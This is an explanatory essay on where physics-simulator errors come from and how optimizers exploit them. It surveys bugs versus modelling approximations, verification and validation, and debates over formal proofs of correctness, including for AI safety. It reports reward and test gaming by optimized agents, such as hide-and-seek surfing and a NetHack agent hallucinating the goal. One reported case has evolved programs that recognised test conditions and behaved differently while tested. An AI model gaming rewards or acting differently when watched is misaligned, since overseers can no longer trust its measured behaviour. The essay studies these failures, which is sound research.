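# Implementation Bugs and Modelling Approximations as Sources of Simulator Exploits

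## How a physics simulator is built and where errors enter

A physics simulator is a program that uses equations to compute how a physical system changes over time. Engineers use simulators to predict how air flows around an aircraft, how a structure carries a load, or whether a robot's gripper will keep hold of a mug. Many projects use the simulator with an optimizer, meaning any search process (evolution, reinforcement learning, an automated design program) that tries many candidates in the simulator and keeps whatever scores best.

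No simulator matches the world exactly, and an optimizer sometimes selects a behaviour that scores well only because of a simulator error and would not score as well in the real system. Such a behaviour is called an exploit. Researchers have recorded many exploits. Some depend on implementation bugs, where the code does not correctly implement the intended equations or algorithm. Others depend on modelling approximations, which are usually deliberate simplifications of the physics and remain even when the code is correct.

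Some people think simulator exploits come mostly from bugs, so correct code would remove them. Others reply that approximations give an optimizer plenty to exploit even in code without bugs. A more hopeful view is that engineers can bound the approximation error and use that bound in a proof about the real system. All three views depend on how a simulator is built.

### From the real system to a run

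Take a box resting on a ramp. The real system includes the grain of the wood, the dust, and the slight give in the cardboard. A modeller leaves nearly all of that out and chooses a physical model: the equations and parameters that stand for the real system, before anyone has written code. For robots and loose objects the core of the model is Newton's second law in a general form. MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter in the manual of a simulator common in robotics research, gives it as

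M·v̇ + c = τ + Jᵀf

Here M is inertia, v̇ is acceleration, and c is the sum of gravity and the forces that arise from rotation. The force from motors and other outside sources is τ, and the force at contacts and other constraints is f. Jᵀ converts f into joint coordinates.

Most of these terms come from textbook mechanics, but the contact force is harder to model. Many simulators treat bodies as perfectly rigid to keep the computation fast. *A Transition-Aware Method for the Simulation of Compliant Contact with Regularized Friction* (Castro, Qu et al., 2019) points out that this can leave the equations with several solutions or none. Other simulators let bodies overlap slightly and push back like stiff springs, and they replace the abrupt grip of real friction with a smooth curve. MuJoCo's developers describe the rigid-contact models and their own softer one as "different approximations to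 physical reality". They note, for instance, that their model assumes every material recovers its shape before the next contact, so a finger that pushes twice in quick succession into soft foam meets the same resistance both times. Such approximations introduce model error even when the code implements them correctly.

The algorithm then uses finite time steps to approximate the continuous change that the equations describe. The simplest rule, explicit Euler, holds the acceleration at its starting value throughout a step of length h, so the new velocity is the old velocity plus h times that acceleration. The real acceleration changes during the step, so the answer drifts from the exact solution, usually less when h is smaller.

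The algorithm also includes a contact solver, which computes the forces or impulses between touching bodies. Contact solvers commonly improve a guess over repeated sweeps and stop before they reach the exact answer. MuJoCo's developers found that, on typical robot models, ten sweeps of one of their solvers gave results practically indistinguishable from the true optimum, though some problems are much harder. The physical model and the algorithm are harder to separate in practice than in theory, because choosing a solver can also mean choosing a physical model. Drake, another robotics simulator, offers two solvers based on different formulations of contact, according to *Discrete Models for Simulation* in its manual.

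Numerical error is the difference between the exact solution of the model's equations and what a correctly coded algorithm computes. It is easy to see when the model stays the same and only the stepping rule changes. MuJoCo's manual compares the simulator's four stepping rules on a complicated pendulum. The motion quickly diverges under two of them, the pendulum loses energy under a third, and it conserves energy well under the fourth, a Runge-Kutta method, which evaluates the acceleration several times per step. The developers also warn that stepping the rotational forces explicitly can make a fast-spinning, lopsided body gain energy, even when the code has no bugs.

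The next step is to write the code. An implementation bug, such as a reversed sign, a wrong index or a mistaken unit, makes the program compute something other than the intended algorithm. *Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Oberkampf and Trucano, 2002), a review from Sandia National Laboratories, lists input files, output files, compilers and operating systems as other places to look for bugs.

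The last step is a run, one execution of the program on one machine with one set of inputs. The machine keeps a limited number of digits, about 8 in single precision and about 16 in double, according to *Numerical Errors*, a help page from the engineering software company Ansys. The machine rounds the result of nearly every operation, which adds rounding error.

### The total error as a sum

Let u be any quantity of interest, such as the distance that a box has moved after 100 seconds. It has five values along the chain:

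- u_real, what the real box does
- u_model, the exact solution of the physical model
- u_alg, what the algorithm would give if a perfect programmer coded it and the computer had unlimited digits
- u_mach, what the same perfect code gives with the digits that the machine has
- u_run, what the actual program prints

The total error is then

u_real − u_run = (u_real − u_model) + (u_model − u_alg) + (u_alg − u_mach) + (u_mach − u_run)

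and the four brackets are, in order, model error, numerical error, rounding error and bugs. The equation always holds, since the intermediate values cancel. Strictly, rounding is a part of numerical error. It has its own bracket because its cause is different and because smaller time steps can make it worse. The same four classes appear in the older literature: Oberkampf and Blottner (1997), in *Issues in Computational Fluid Dynamics Code Verification and Validation*, sorted the errors of fluid simulations into physical modelling, discretization and solution, programming, and round-off.

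Oberkampf and Trucano divide the total error differently. They add a term for measurement error, because nature can only be observed through instruments, and keep one term for the model. They split the rest into the error that would remain even as the grid spacing and time step shrink to zero, and the error that comes from using a finite grid and time step on a real computer. That last term combines rounding errors and programming mistakes with the error from finite steps. This grouping reasonably reflects what an engineer can see from outside, since an engineer normally has only u_run and a measurement of u_real out of the five values listed above.

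Oberkampf and Trucano warn that the error terms can sum to zero without each being zero, because a large error in one can cancel a large error in another. A simulation can therefore match an experiment and still contain a bug. Calibration, the common practice of adjusting unmeasured parameters until the output fits the data, makes this more likely. Oberkampf and Trucano accept it where the numerical error is demonstrably small, but call it "weakly defensible" where the error is known to be large because a finer grid would take too much computation. If a friction coefficient is tuned to make a faulty program agree with a laboratory test, its value compensates for the fault, and the program may give poor answers in any other situation.

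### Verification and validation

Computational engineers check a simulation through verification and validation. The standard definitions come from the *Guide for the Verification and Validation of Computational Fluid Dynamics Simulations* (1998), a consensus document from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA). Verification means determining that a program accurately represents its developers' description of the model and the solution to that model. Validation means determining how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended uses. *Development and Use of Engineering Standards for Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Lee, Ghia and colleagues, 2016), a paper on revising the guide, describes verification as giving evidence that the model is solved correctly and validation as giving evidence that it is the right model to solve.

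Verification deals with numerical error, rounding and bugs, while validation deals with model error. Validation works properly only once verification has shown that the other three are small.

Engineers verify a program by running it on simplified problems and comparing its results with a known exact or highly accurate solution. They also refine the grid and the time step and check whether the error shrinks towards zero as theory predicts. Lee and colleagues distinguish code verification, which checks whether the algorithm and the programming are right, from solution verification, which estimates the numerical error of a particular computation whose exact answer is unknown. Engineers validate a model by comparing it with measurements. The AIAA committee recommended starting with "unit problems", which are experiments on special hardware that isolate one physical effect, and then moving through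 increasingly realistic cases to the complete machine.

The committee wrote that budgets and intended uses usually determine when either activity stops, and that comprehensive proofs of correctness did not exist for complex simulations. Four years later, Oberkampf and Trucano thought such proofs were unlikely ever to exist for fluid dynamics codes, and they compared verification to building a legal case, in which evidence accumulates but is never final. Researchers have since produced machine-checked proofs of some numerical programs. Oberkampf and Trucano also reported the engineer Patrick Roache's opposing view that code verification can be completed, like the proof of a theorem, provided that the tests exercise every line and the code does not change afterwards.

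The guide defines error as a recognizable deficiency that does not come from lack of knowledge. Where knowledge is lacking, as with the exact roughness of a turbine blade, it uses the term uncertainty. It divides errors into acknowledged errors, which developers know about and accept, and unacknowledged errors, which are blunders such as programming errors. Acknowledged errors include round-off and the physical approximations that make a problem tractable. Oberkampf and Trucano add the step from continuous to discrete equations to the acknowledged kind, and wrong input data and compiler faults to the unacknowledged kind.

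An engineer can in principle measure an acknowledged error because its origin is known, though knowing that an error is present does not give its size. For unacknowledged errors, Oberkampf and Trucano write, there is no straightforward way to estimate or bound the contribution. A modelling approximation is normally an acknowledged error and an implementation bug an unacknowledged one, but there are exceptions. If a user enters the wrong density for a fluid, the program correctly solves the wrong model, and an unacknowledged mistake becomes part of the model error. MuJoCo's developers knowingly omit a term from the contact computation because it is too complicated to differentiate, and they document the resulting bias, but someone who had read only the equations of motion might well report it as a bug.

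### What an optimizer does with an error

Ordinary users choose inputs for reasons unrelated to the simulator's faults. An engineer, for example, simulates a particular valve because the company makes it. Oberkampf and Trucano compare the checking that such users do to random testing. They consider this checking very effective at uncovering errors, though the users find the errors by accident.

An optimizer picks inputs because they score well, and an error can raise a score. Write S(x) for the real score of a design x and e(x) for the error in its simulated score, so that the simulator shows S(x) + e(x). Let x* be the design that wins in the simulator and x° the design that is truly best. Since x* won,

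S(x*) + e(x*) ≥ S(x°) + e(x°)

and therefore

e(x*) − e(x°) ≥ S(x°) − S(x*) ≥ 0

So the error favours the winner over the truly best design by at least as much as the real performance that the winner gives up. Only errors that vary between designs do harm, because an error that is the same for every design cancels. The inequality holds whether e comes from a bug, a coarse time step or a simplified law of friction.

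Validation offers limited protection against this. The AIAA guide reserves the word "prediction" for using a model under conditions in which nobody has validated it, and states that verification and validation do not directly establish the accuracy of predictions. For those conditions, NPARC Alliance's *Glossary of Verification and Validation Terms*, which NASA hosts, advises citing the verification results and the most similar validated case. An engineer can choose to stay near that case, but an optimizer has no reason to do so unless someone builds the restriction into the search. MuJoCo's developers remark that no simulation is fast enough for optimization, since any gain in speed goes into longer planning horizons or more samples. More samples give the optimizer more chances to stray from the validated case and find errors that improve its score.

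### A ramp that moves boxes

A small example shows how implementation bugs differ from modelling approximations. A designer, human or program, has to produce a ramp that moves boxes without a motor, and the reward is the distance a box travels in the simulator. The site fixes the ramp's slope at 0.3, about 17 degrees, and the friction coefficient μ is 0.5. According to MuJoCo's manual, this coefficient can be interpreted as the slope above which a flat object begins to slip, so a real box would stay where it is and the ramp should score zero.

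For a box of mass m on a slope of angle θ, gravity pulls the box downhill with force mg sin θ, and the slope exerts a normal force N = mg cos θ. With g = 9.81 m/s², and per unit mass, the downhill force is 2.82 m/s² and the maximum friction force, μN, is 4.70 m/s².

In Version A the physical model is ordinary friction, which opposes sliding with force μN, but the programmer has reversed the sign. As soon as gravity starts the box moving, friction pushes it along instead of holding it back:

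a = g sin θ + μg cos θ = 2.82 + 4.70 ≈ 7.5 m/s²

That is well over twice the acceleration of a box on a frictionless ramp. A box shoved uphill would also speed up, at about 1.9 m/s², because the reversed friction adds energy that has no physical source.

Version B has no coding mistake. Its developers chose a smoothed friction law for the physical model, because such a law gives the friction force directly from the velocity v and spares the program from deciding at every instant whether the box is stuck or sliding:

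F = μN·v/√(v² + ε²), with ε = 0.01 m/s

At speeds well above ε the friction is almost exactly μN, as it should be. At zero speed there is no friction at all, so a resting box has nothing to hold it and begins to slide. It stops accelerating when friction balances gravity:

μ·mg cos θ·v/√(v² + ε²) = mg sin θ

Mass and gravity cancel, which leaves v/√(v² + ε²) = tan θ/μ = 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Squaring gives v² = 0.36(v² + ε²), so 0.64v² = 0.36ε² and v = 0.75ε. The box reaches its steady downhill speed of 7.5 mm/s within a few hundredths of a second. After 100 seconds it has moved 0.75 m, and the designer receives the reward.

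Users of real simulators encounter this creep. In *Simulation of an inclined plane using Spatial Contact Force*, a July 2025 question on the MathWorks forum, Aaron described a simulated block that slid however shallow the slope and however high the friction. The reply identified a mistake in the set-up: the joint holding the block left no normal force at the contact, and so no friction. It added that the block would still slide with a more suitable joint, because under the smoothed law there is always some speed at which friction equals the downhill pull. The set-up mistake, an unacknowledged error, and the smoothing, an acknowledged one, therefore produced the same symptom. Aaron looked for the fault because a real block would stay put on a gentle slope, but an optimizer rewarded for distance would have kept the design.

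The creep in Version B is larger than most engineers would accept. Castro and colleagues give 10⁻⁴ m/s as a typical value for the speed below which their simulator treats an object as sticking. Friction in their model increases linearly with speed up to that value, so on this ramp the box would creep at 0.06 mm/s and take about three and a half hours to cover 0.75 m. Smaller values require more computing time. At 10⁻⁴ m/s, some of their integrators already needed steps as short as a tenth of a microsecond for grasping tasks lasting tenths of a second. Drake's *Continuous Models for Simulation* warns that with longer, fixed steps, the program can miss the change between slipping and sticking. The compromise is reasonable for most purposes. In the 2019 forum thread *stiction for ElasticFoundationForce*, the developer Michael Sherman told Jiang that the simulator Simbody always allows a little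 creep, which is slow enough to neglect for most uses. The creep does matter when a reward depends on distance covered over a long run.

Version B can also pick up the other errors in the sum. With explicit Euler and a time step of 10 milliseconds, the computed speed keeps alternating between about 4 and 15 mm/s. It averages 9.3 mm/s, so the box covers 0.93 m in 100 seconds, of which 0.75 m is model error and 0.18 m is numerical error. A step of one microsecond removes nearly all the numerical error, but if the program stores the position in single precision, the box stops 0.25 m from its starting point. Neighbouring single-precision numbers there are about 30 nanometres apart, so the machine rounds away the 7.5 nanometres that each step should add. This rounding error cancels two thirds of the model error, so at a glance the output would look more realistic.

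If the designer may also choose the slope, the search finds the one where the error moves the box farthest. The creep speed is ε·r/√(1 − r²), where r = (tan θ)/μ, and it grows without limit as the slope approaches the point where a real box would slip. When tan θ is 0.49, a real box stays still, but the simulated one creeps at 49 mm/s and travels 4.9 m in 100 seconds, more than six times as far as on the original ramp.

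Versions A and B both reward a ramp that fails in reality, but checking the simulated motion against the equations the program was meant to solve shows how they differ. For a box already sliding down the original slope, Version A's equations give an acceleration of 2.82 − 4.70 = −1.9 m/s², so the box should slow down. In the run it speeds up at 7.5 m/s², and correcting one sign in the code fixes this. In Version B, the downhill pull per unit of mass is 2.82 m/s² and the smoothed friction at 7.5 mm/s is 0.6 × 4.70 = 2.82 m/s², so the box moves at constant speed as its equation requires, and there is no coding error to correct. A smaller ε would slow the box, but stopping it would require a different law of friction.

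## The case that exploits are bugs and correct code removes them

Once a programmer corrects the reversed sign in Version A of the ramp, no search can exploit it again. People who think exploits come mostly from bugs expect most cases to go this way. In their view, each repair removes one false reward, and a project that keeps fixing bugs ends up with a simulator in which only physically possible behaviour scores well.

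There are good reasons to hold this view. A bug is a definite mistake, so it has a correct fix. The fix lasts if the programmer adds a test that fails when the mistake returns. An optimizer can also gain far more from a bug than from an approximation. On a long enough ramp, reversed friction would carry a box about 38 km in 100 seconds, whereas the smoothed friction of Version B moves it 0.75 m.

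The optimizer itself helps find the bugs. Ordinary users come across faults by accident, but an optimizer tries thousands of candidates, many of which no engineer would think of, and keeps those that score well because of an error. Lehman, Clune and colleagues call this "unintended debugging" in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), which presents 32 of the 90 anecdotes that researchers sent them about evolution run inside computers. They argue that exploits can advance the research by exposing faults that would otherwise stay hidden. They do not claim that debugging would remove every exploit.

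### Bugs that evolution found

One of the clearest cases Lehman and colleagues describe dates from 1997, when Robert Feldt tried to evolve control software for the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. A hook on the aircraft catches a cable, and the software adjusts the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They worked by applying an enormous force. The number was too large for the program to store, so it rolled over to zero, and the simulator scored the landing as if it had put no strain on the aircraft or pilot. Feldt later proposed evolution as a method of testing software, and Lehman and colleagues count that work among the foundations of the field now called search-based software engineering.

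Such a search can find bugs that ordinary use does not reveal. A team at the University of Freiburg applied a simple evolutionary algorithm to the Atari game *Q\*bert*. The algorithm found a sequence of moves that stopped the game from advancing to the next level and made it award points indefinitely. The best published score rose from around 24,000 to nearly a million. People had played the game for decades, and its original developers, who had written a different version, did not know of the bug.

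The best-known case in a physics simulator comes from work Karl Sims published in 1994, in which he evolved virtual creatures made of jointed rectangular blocks. A genetic algorithm varied both their bodies and the control networks that drove their joints. To breed jumpers, Sims rewarded the greatest height that the lowest part of the creature reached. According to Lehman and colleagues, some creatures instead knocked corners of two of their own body parts together in a certain way, and a fault in the code for detecting and resolving collisions threw them into the air. A correct collision routine would apply equal and opposite forces to the two parts, which cannot by themselves lift the creature's centre of mass.

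Sims warned in 1994 that the simulated physics had to be reasonably accurate, because any bugs that let energy leak in, "or even round-off errors, will inevitably be discovered and exploited". Sims called finding bugs this way a lazy and often amusing approach to debugging a physical model, though not necessarily the most practical one. Sims's web page about the project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, links to a video of outtakes with other unexpected methods of cheating.

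Lehman and colleagues report that after the patches the creatures evolved many ways of moving that broke no physical law. They describe a similar case in *NERO*, a 2005 video game in which players train robots by evolution. During development, the robots evolved a wiggle that let them climb vertical walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the Torque game engine. After the team fixed the bug, the robots walked around the walls. Both cases support the view well because, in each account, the exploit came from faulty code, the programmers repaired it, and the search then produced the kind of behaviour they had wanted.

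### Hide-and-seek

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is probably the most famous case of agents exploiting a simulator, but it fits the view less well. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train two teams in the simulator MuJoCo. Each team had one to three players, and the arena contained movable boxes, two ramps and fixed walls. Hiders gained a point while all of them were out of sight and lost one while a seeker could see any of them. A game lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 96. Each player was a sphere that moved by applying a force to itself and could grab objects or lock them in place.

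After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers started using ramps to climb in, and 10 million games later the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there. The researchers thought this would be the last stage, but at around 380 million games the seekers began to climb a locked ramp onto a box, grab the box beneath them and push themselves along, "surfing" to the shelter. "We were not expecting that to happen," Bowen Baker said in Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

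Surfing was one of several exploits. Engadget's *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek* described hiders that permanently removed ramps by shoving them through walls at a certain angle. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reported that seekers could launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the order of some of the fixes. The first version of the arena had no boundary, so hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The designers then enclosed the arena and added a penalty for leaving it. In the published version, a player loses 10 points for straying outside an 18-metre square. In a simpler version of the arena, players also lose points for taking an object outside. Agents later found more exploits, including surfing.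 OpenAI concedes in its blog post on the project that building environments is not easy and that agents quite often exploit the environment or the physics engine in unintended ways.

A penalty removes the incentive to use an exploit but leaves the physics unchanged. Surfing stayed possible in the published environment, and at about 458 million games, by Quanta Magazine's count, the hiders countered it by locking every box before the seekers could move. None of these accounts describes a correction to MuJoCo's code. Baker and colleagues end their paper by asking for methods of generating environments without such behaviour.

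### Newer cases

*AI Finds A Way* is a sequel to the 2020 collection and shares two of its authors. It tells 26 anecdotes from across machine learning, 16 of them new and first-hand. Dharna and colleagues separate exploits of a badly chosen reward from exploits of a badly constrained environment. They say curing the second kind usually means fixing bugs or enforcing rules that the designers had left implicit. In one such case, researchers were training agents to fight small battles in the video game *StarCraft II*. The rewards rose as hoped, but when the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents were running their units out of the area where they could control them, and the game's built-in AI then took over and fought well. Changing the boundary logic stopped this.

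The anecdotes about large language models and other foundation models mostly concern rewards and automated judges, and none involves an error in a physics engine, but one is still relevant to simulators. Researchers used a language model's judgments of progress to train an agent for the dungeon game *NetHack*, where the task was to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. The agent succeeded 40% of the time, which was unprecedented, but it did so without leaving the first level. It ate a monster that causes hallucinations, which randomly change how every creature on the screen looks, and waited until one looked like the Oracle. Earlier algorithms tested on the same task had not found this trick. Dharna and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume an environment is free of such hacks, because a more capable search may find ones that a weaker search missed. Stronger optimizers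 are therefore better for testing simulators.

*EC surprising us again* (University of Tsukuba, 2026) describes a student who evolved soft robots in simulation. The best score per generation started low, rose steadily and then levelled off, as it should. The supervisor knew the problem was tricky and asked for a video, which showed the robot exploiting a bug in the physics simulation to fly away. The post does not identify the bug.

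The most ordinary coding mistakes are surprisingly hard to find in these collections. Lehman and colleagues have a section on unintended debugging, and Dharna and colleagues have one on environmental weaknesses, but neither traces an exploit to a reversed sign, a pair of bodies that the collision code failed to check, or a simulator that failed to reset its state properly between runs. Sims's jumpers come close to the second kind, but the fault there lay in how the code handled a collision, and nothing suggests that it skipped one. The *Q\*bert* bug looks a little like the third, since the game got stuck between levels, but nobody knows the cause. Exploits of all three kinds may well exist, but people who report exploits tend to describe what the creature did and seldom identify the faulty line. This is awkward for the view that a definite mistake lies behind each exploit.

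### How good a tester an optimizer is

The Tsukuba robot also shows a limit of using optimizers as testers. A test needs a test oracle, a rule that decides whether an output is wrong. An optimizer has only the score, and a flying robot scores well. It can produce the input that triggers a bug, but somebody else has to recognise the result as absurd. Flight is easy to recognise on video, but a gripper holding a mug with 10% less force than it would really need is hard to spot.

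An optimizer is also drawn to bugs that raise the score and steers away from those that lower it, so the latter can stay in the code unnoticed. One was found by luck in 1996, when David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving controllers for a simulated robot arm and noticed that the search was taking five times as long as before. A recent change to the simulator had introduced a bug that disabled the arm's main motor. The evolved controllers compensated by turning the elbow slowly away from the target and whipping it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round. Lehman and colleagues also include this case, in which the delay prompted the researchers to look, since nothing scored suspiciously well.

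Finding an exploit can also take a lot of training. Surfing appeared about 270 million games after the stage the researchers had expected to be the last. While one large exploit dominates the search, smaller ones are unlikely to appear until somebody removes it.

### Whether exploits stop after a repair

In the stories of Sims's creatures and of *NERO*, the fixes apparently ended the exploits. In other cases, one fix was not enough. Charles Ofria, who studied self-replicating programs, wanted to keep them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so the system tested each mutant separately and deleted any that had sped up. The programs evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying during the test. Ofria made the test inputs resemble the normal ones, and the programs evolved to perform the tasks that sped them up only some of the time, so some of them passed. Tracking copying rates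 down each line of descent finally worked. The loophole was in the design of the test, but the case shows that a patch can redirect a search without ending the exploits. In another anecdote, physicists patched a model of the forces between carbon atoms, got a second result that violated physical law, and gave up the collaboration.

These stories are weak evidence either way. Lehman and colleagues were compiling what they call a "greatest hits" collection, and a story usually ends when the researchers get a usable result, which may happen long before the simulator is free of exploits. None of the stories includes a count of exploits before and after a repair.

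A repair is also permanent only in the program that receives it. When other researchers rebuilt Sims's system on ordinary PCs, they used off-the-shelf physics engines, which Sims's patches did not fix. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers for Physically Simulated Creatures* (2001) set out to warn readers about the deficiencies of those engines. The disabled motor came from a change to a simulator that had worked before. Roache claimed that code verification can be completed, provided the code does not change afterwards, but research simulators change all the time.

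### What these authors call a bug

Much of the apparent support for this view depends on using the word "bug" loosely. Lehman and colleagues distinguish "edge cases, bugs, or minor flaws in the implemented laws of physics", but they also call it a bug when some of Sims's swimmers gained speed from the errors of a simple Euler integrator, though a correct implementation of that integrator would make the same errors. Sims himself warned of round-off errors as well as bugs, and round-off errors also occur in correct code.

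Dharna and colleagues write that the seekers exploited "a bug in the physics simulator" by surfing, but they then quote OpenAI's explanation that players could apply a force to themselves whether or not they were on the ground. The program implemented the movement rule its designers had chosen, so surfing came from a simplification in the physical model. Baker and colleagues refer instead to "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment". The ramps are harder to classify because the published accounts do not specify why a ramp forced into a corner could pass through a wall. The cause could be the contact model, since MuJoCo lets bodies overlap slightly by design, but it could also be too long a time step or a coding mistake.

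Dharna and colleagues also speak of bugs when they describe a simulated humanoid that slid along on its hips with its feet off the ground. The researchers say they had deliberately switched off the rule that ended a run when the robot fell over. Nothing in their account suggests faulty physics, and a real robot might be able to move in a similar way, in which case the behaviour is not a simulator exploit.

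A defender of this view can fairly answer that some of these simplifications would be as easy to fix as a bug. For example, OpenAI's programmers could have stopped the surfing by letting a player push itself along only while it was touching the floor. But that would have changed the physical model, and checking the code against the original model would not have shown that the change was needed.

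## The case that approximations remain exploitable in correct code

People who distrust approximations more than bugs regard the surfing in hide-and-seek as a typical exploit. Programmers correct code by making it match its specification, the written statement of what the program must compute. A simulator's specification comes from its physical model, which leaves things out before anyone writes code. Even a machine-checked proof that the program meets its specification for every permitted input does not remove those omissions.

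Some practitioners took this view early. In *Letter to the Editor* (1979), a developer with ten years' experience of statistical and econometric software divided errors into implementation bugs and specification errors, and could not recall a time when a proof of correctness would have been useful. This is only one person's memory, but others soon argued for the same view.

### What a proof of correctness covers

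On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radar had picked up the rising moon. The people assessing the threat thought an attack unlikely, partly because Khrushchev was in New York, and nobody launched a counter-attack. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) saw no reason to think that proving the warning system's program correct would have prevented the false alarm. The program had not failed by the standards of its model, which did not include the moon.

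Smith's diagram places a model between the program and the world. Designers start with a limited model of the world. For example, the designers of a traffic light with a metal sensor under the road model traffic as objects containing a certain amount of metal, so cyclists are left waiting at red lights. Designers then use their model to write a specification, which describes the right behaviour, and a program, which gives the steps for producing it. A proof of correctness shows that anything obeying the program will satisfy the specification. It concerns only the link between the program and the model, and Smith wrote that nobody had a theory of the link between the model and the world.

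Even a proof that a program meets its specification may not show that the program does what its author intended. Smith imagines a program that must split a number C into factors A and B, where the specification is A × B = C. If the input is 14, the answer 1 and 14 meets the specification, so the program can still be proved correct. If the author rules out 1 as a factor, −1 and −14 still pass. Smith therefore proposed that computer scientists replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency" between two formal descriptions. Smith still thought the proofs worth attempting, because doing so forces people to state their model completely and reveals many simple bugs.

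Smith's scheme applies to the ramp. Engineers could prove that Version B solves its smoothed friction law, and the box would still creep downhill. Smith also notes that running a program in a simulation tests it only against the model. If engineers train and test a robot's controller in the same simulator, the test contains the same approximations as the training, so a controller that exploits them will pass.

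### Fetzer and the replies

In *Program Verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) made the more radical claim that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility". He argued that talk of verifying programs confuses algorithms with programs running on machines. Deduction can establish an algorithm's properties because an algorithm is a logical structure, but a running program is part of a physical chain of causes, and only experience shows how physical things behave.

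Ten researchers replied in an angry letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), and accused Fetzer of attacking a parody. They said that nobody in the field had promised absolute certainty about physical machines, and that several published papers had carefully set out the limits of proofs. They also pointed to proofs about compilers, operating systems and hardware. Fetzer answered that these too are physical things once somebody builds and runs them, so they can't be proved conclusively and only inconclusive methods apply.

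Fetzer took the strong claim from Tony Hoare, one of the founders of the field, who had written that programming is an exact science because pure deduction from a program's text can in principle reveal all the consequences of executing it. Jon Barwise (1989) repeated the passage in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, and a reader, Richard Dudley of MIT, pointed out that it omitted Hoare's words "in any given environment" after "executing it". Barwise replied that "environment" could mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them. Fetzer is right that proving the consequences of execution is impossible if the word means the physical surroundings, but such a proof is possible for a mathematical model, and its usefulness then depends on how well the model fits the real surroundings.

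How much that matters depends on what the model describes. Barwise reports that Bevier, Young and a different Smith replied to Fetzer that a physical logic gate behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that the difference doesn't matter. This seems right for computers. None of the exploits in the collections of anecdotes came from a faulty chip, and a simulator's user can usually trust the machine to execute the code. Fetzer's gap between program and hardware is therefore the less important one here.

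The gap between the model and the environment is much wider. Barwise distinguishes the correctness of a program from the correctness of a computer system, which has to carry out a task in the real world. Proving a system correct would require a reliable model of the computer, its users and its environment. Barwise thought that many of the "bugs" in released programs are situations that nobody anticipated, and he called it the "Fallacy of Identification" to confuse a mathematical model with the thing it describes.

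Others thought Fetzer had overstated the case. Ladkin (2019) gives a refutation of a few lines in *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list. If the specification is a statement that is always true, every program meets it, including programs that run on real hardware, and the proof takes one step. This refutes the claim that such a proof is impossible, but the guarantee is empty because a proof is only as useful as its specification.

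The two sides ended up closer than their tone suggested. In an online exchange, Fetzer insisted that program verification can exist as a branch of applied mathematics, and Barwise saw it the same way. Nancy Leveson had signed the letter against Fetzer. In a later column in the same magazine, quoted by the blogger egdaylight, she wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models" and that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements.

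### Numerical models of nature

The arguments so far concern programs in general. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) applies similar reasoning to programs that solve physical equations. It uses "verification" in the everyday sense of showing that something is true, and argues that nobody can do this for a model of a natural system. Truth is provable only in a closed system, such as a piece of mathematics, where it follows from the meanings of the symbols. The mathematical parts of a simulator may be closed in this sense. But a groundwater model also requires values for how easily water passes through the rock, and geologists measure that in a few places, usually on a much smaller scale than the blocks into which the model divides the ground.

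Oreskes and colleagues argue that comparing such a model's output with an exact solution is a critical step in developing the code, but doesn't show whether either matches nature. The comparison also covers only problems simple enough to have exact solutions, and people build numerical models to go beyond those. They consider comparison with measurements better, but several different models can reproduce the same measurements. This is a particular problem when an optimizer uses the model. Two friction laws may give the same results for every case that engineers have measured but different results for a design that nobody has built, and the optimizer can choose that design.

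They also cite a review of five groundwater models whose predictions researchers later compared with what happened. None of the five had predicted accurately. In several cases the modellers had tuned the model to a short run of data that did not cover the range of natural conditions.

Five groundwater models are a small sample, and aquifers are unusually hard to test. An engineer can measure a robot arm's friction on a bench and repeat the experiment a hundred times, but nobody can do the same with an aquifer over fifty years. Scientists also disagree about the general conclusion. *Testing ecological models* (Rykiel, 1996) found that some authors called validation essential while others, including Oreskes and colleagues, called it impossible. Part of the disagreement is about what "validation" means. Under the AIAA's definition it is a matter of degree, and Oreskes and colleagues accept that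 measurements can support a model more or less strongly. They hold the modeller responsible for showing how closely the model corresponds to the world and where it stops doing so.

The computational mechanics specialists Babuška and Oden (2006) similarly called the validation of mathematical models the major bottleneck. They argued in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* that engineers can verify codes and solutions with a high degree of confidence, although the methods still need work.

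### The same dispute in AI safety

Some researchers hope to prove that advanced AI systems will behave safely, and their critics have revived Smith's argument. One critic, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests Python programs on randomly generated inputs. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds lists four levels: the properties that should always hold, the specification, the implementation and reality. Each step between levels is a substantial difficulty for formal methods.

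Hatfield-Dodds applies this to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which proposes a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves an AI system safe according to both. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, since somebody must still show that the world model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer that people ask directly what might go wrong and why, but still wants formal verification to be part of a broad portfolio of methods.

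The talk also warns that a proof which treats a computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers leads to "completely irrelevant" conclusions. That goes too far for a physics simulator, because such a proof still covers the algorithm, and an engineer who can bound the rounding error separately can add it to the result.

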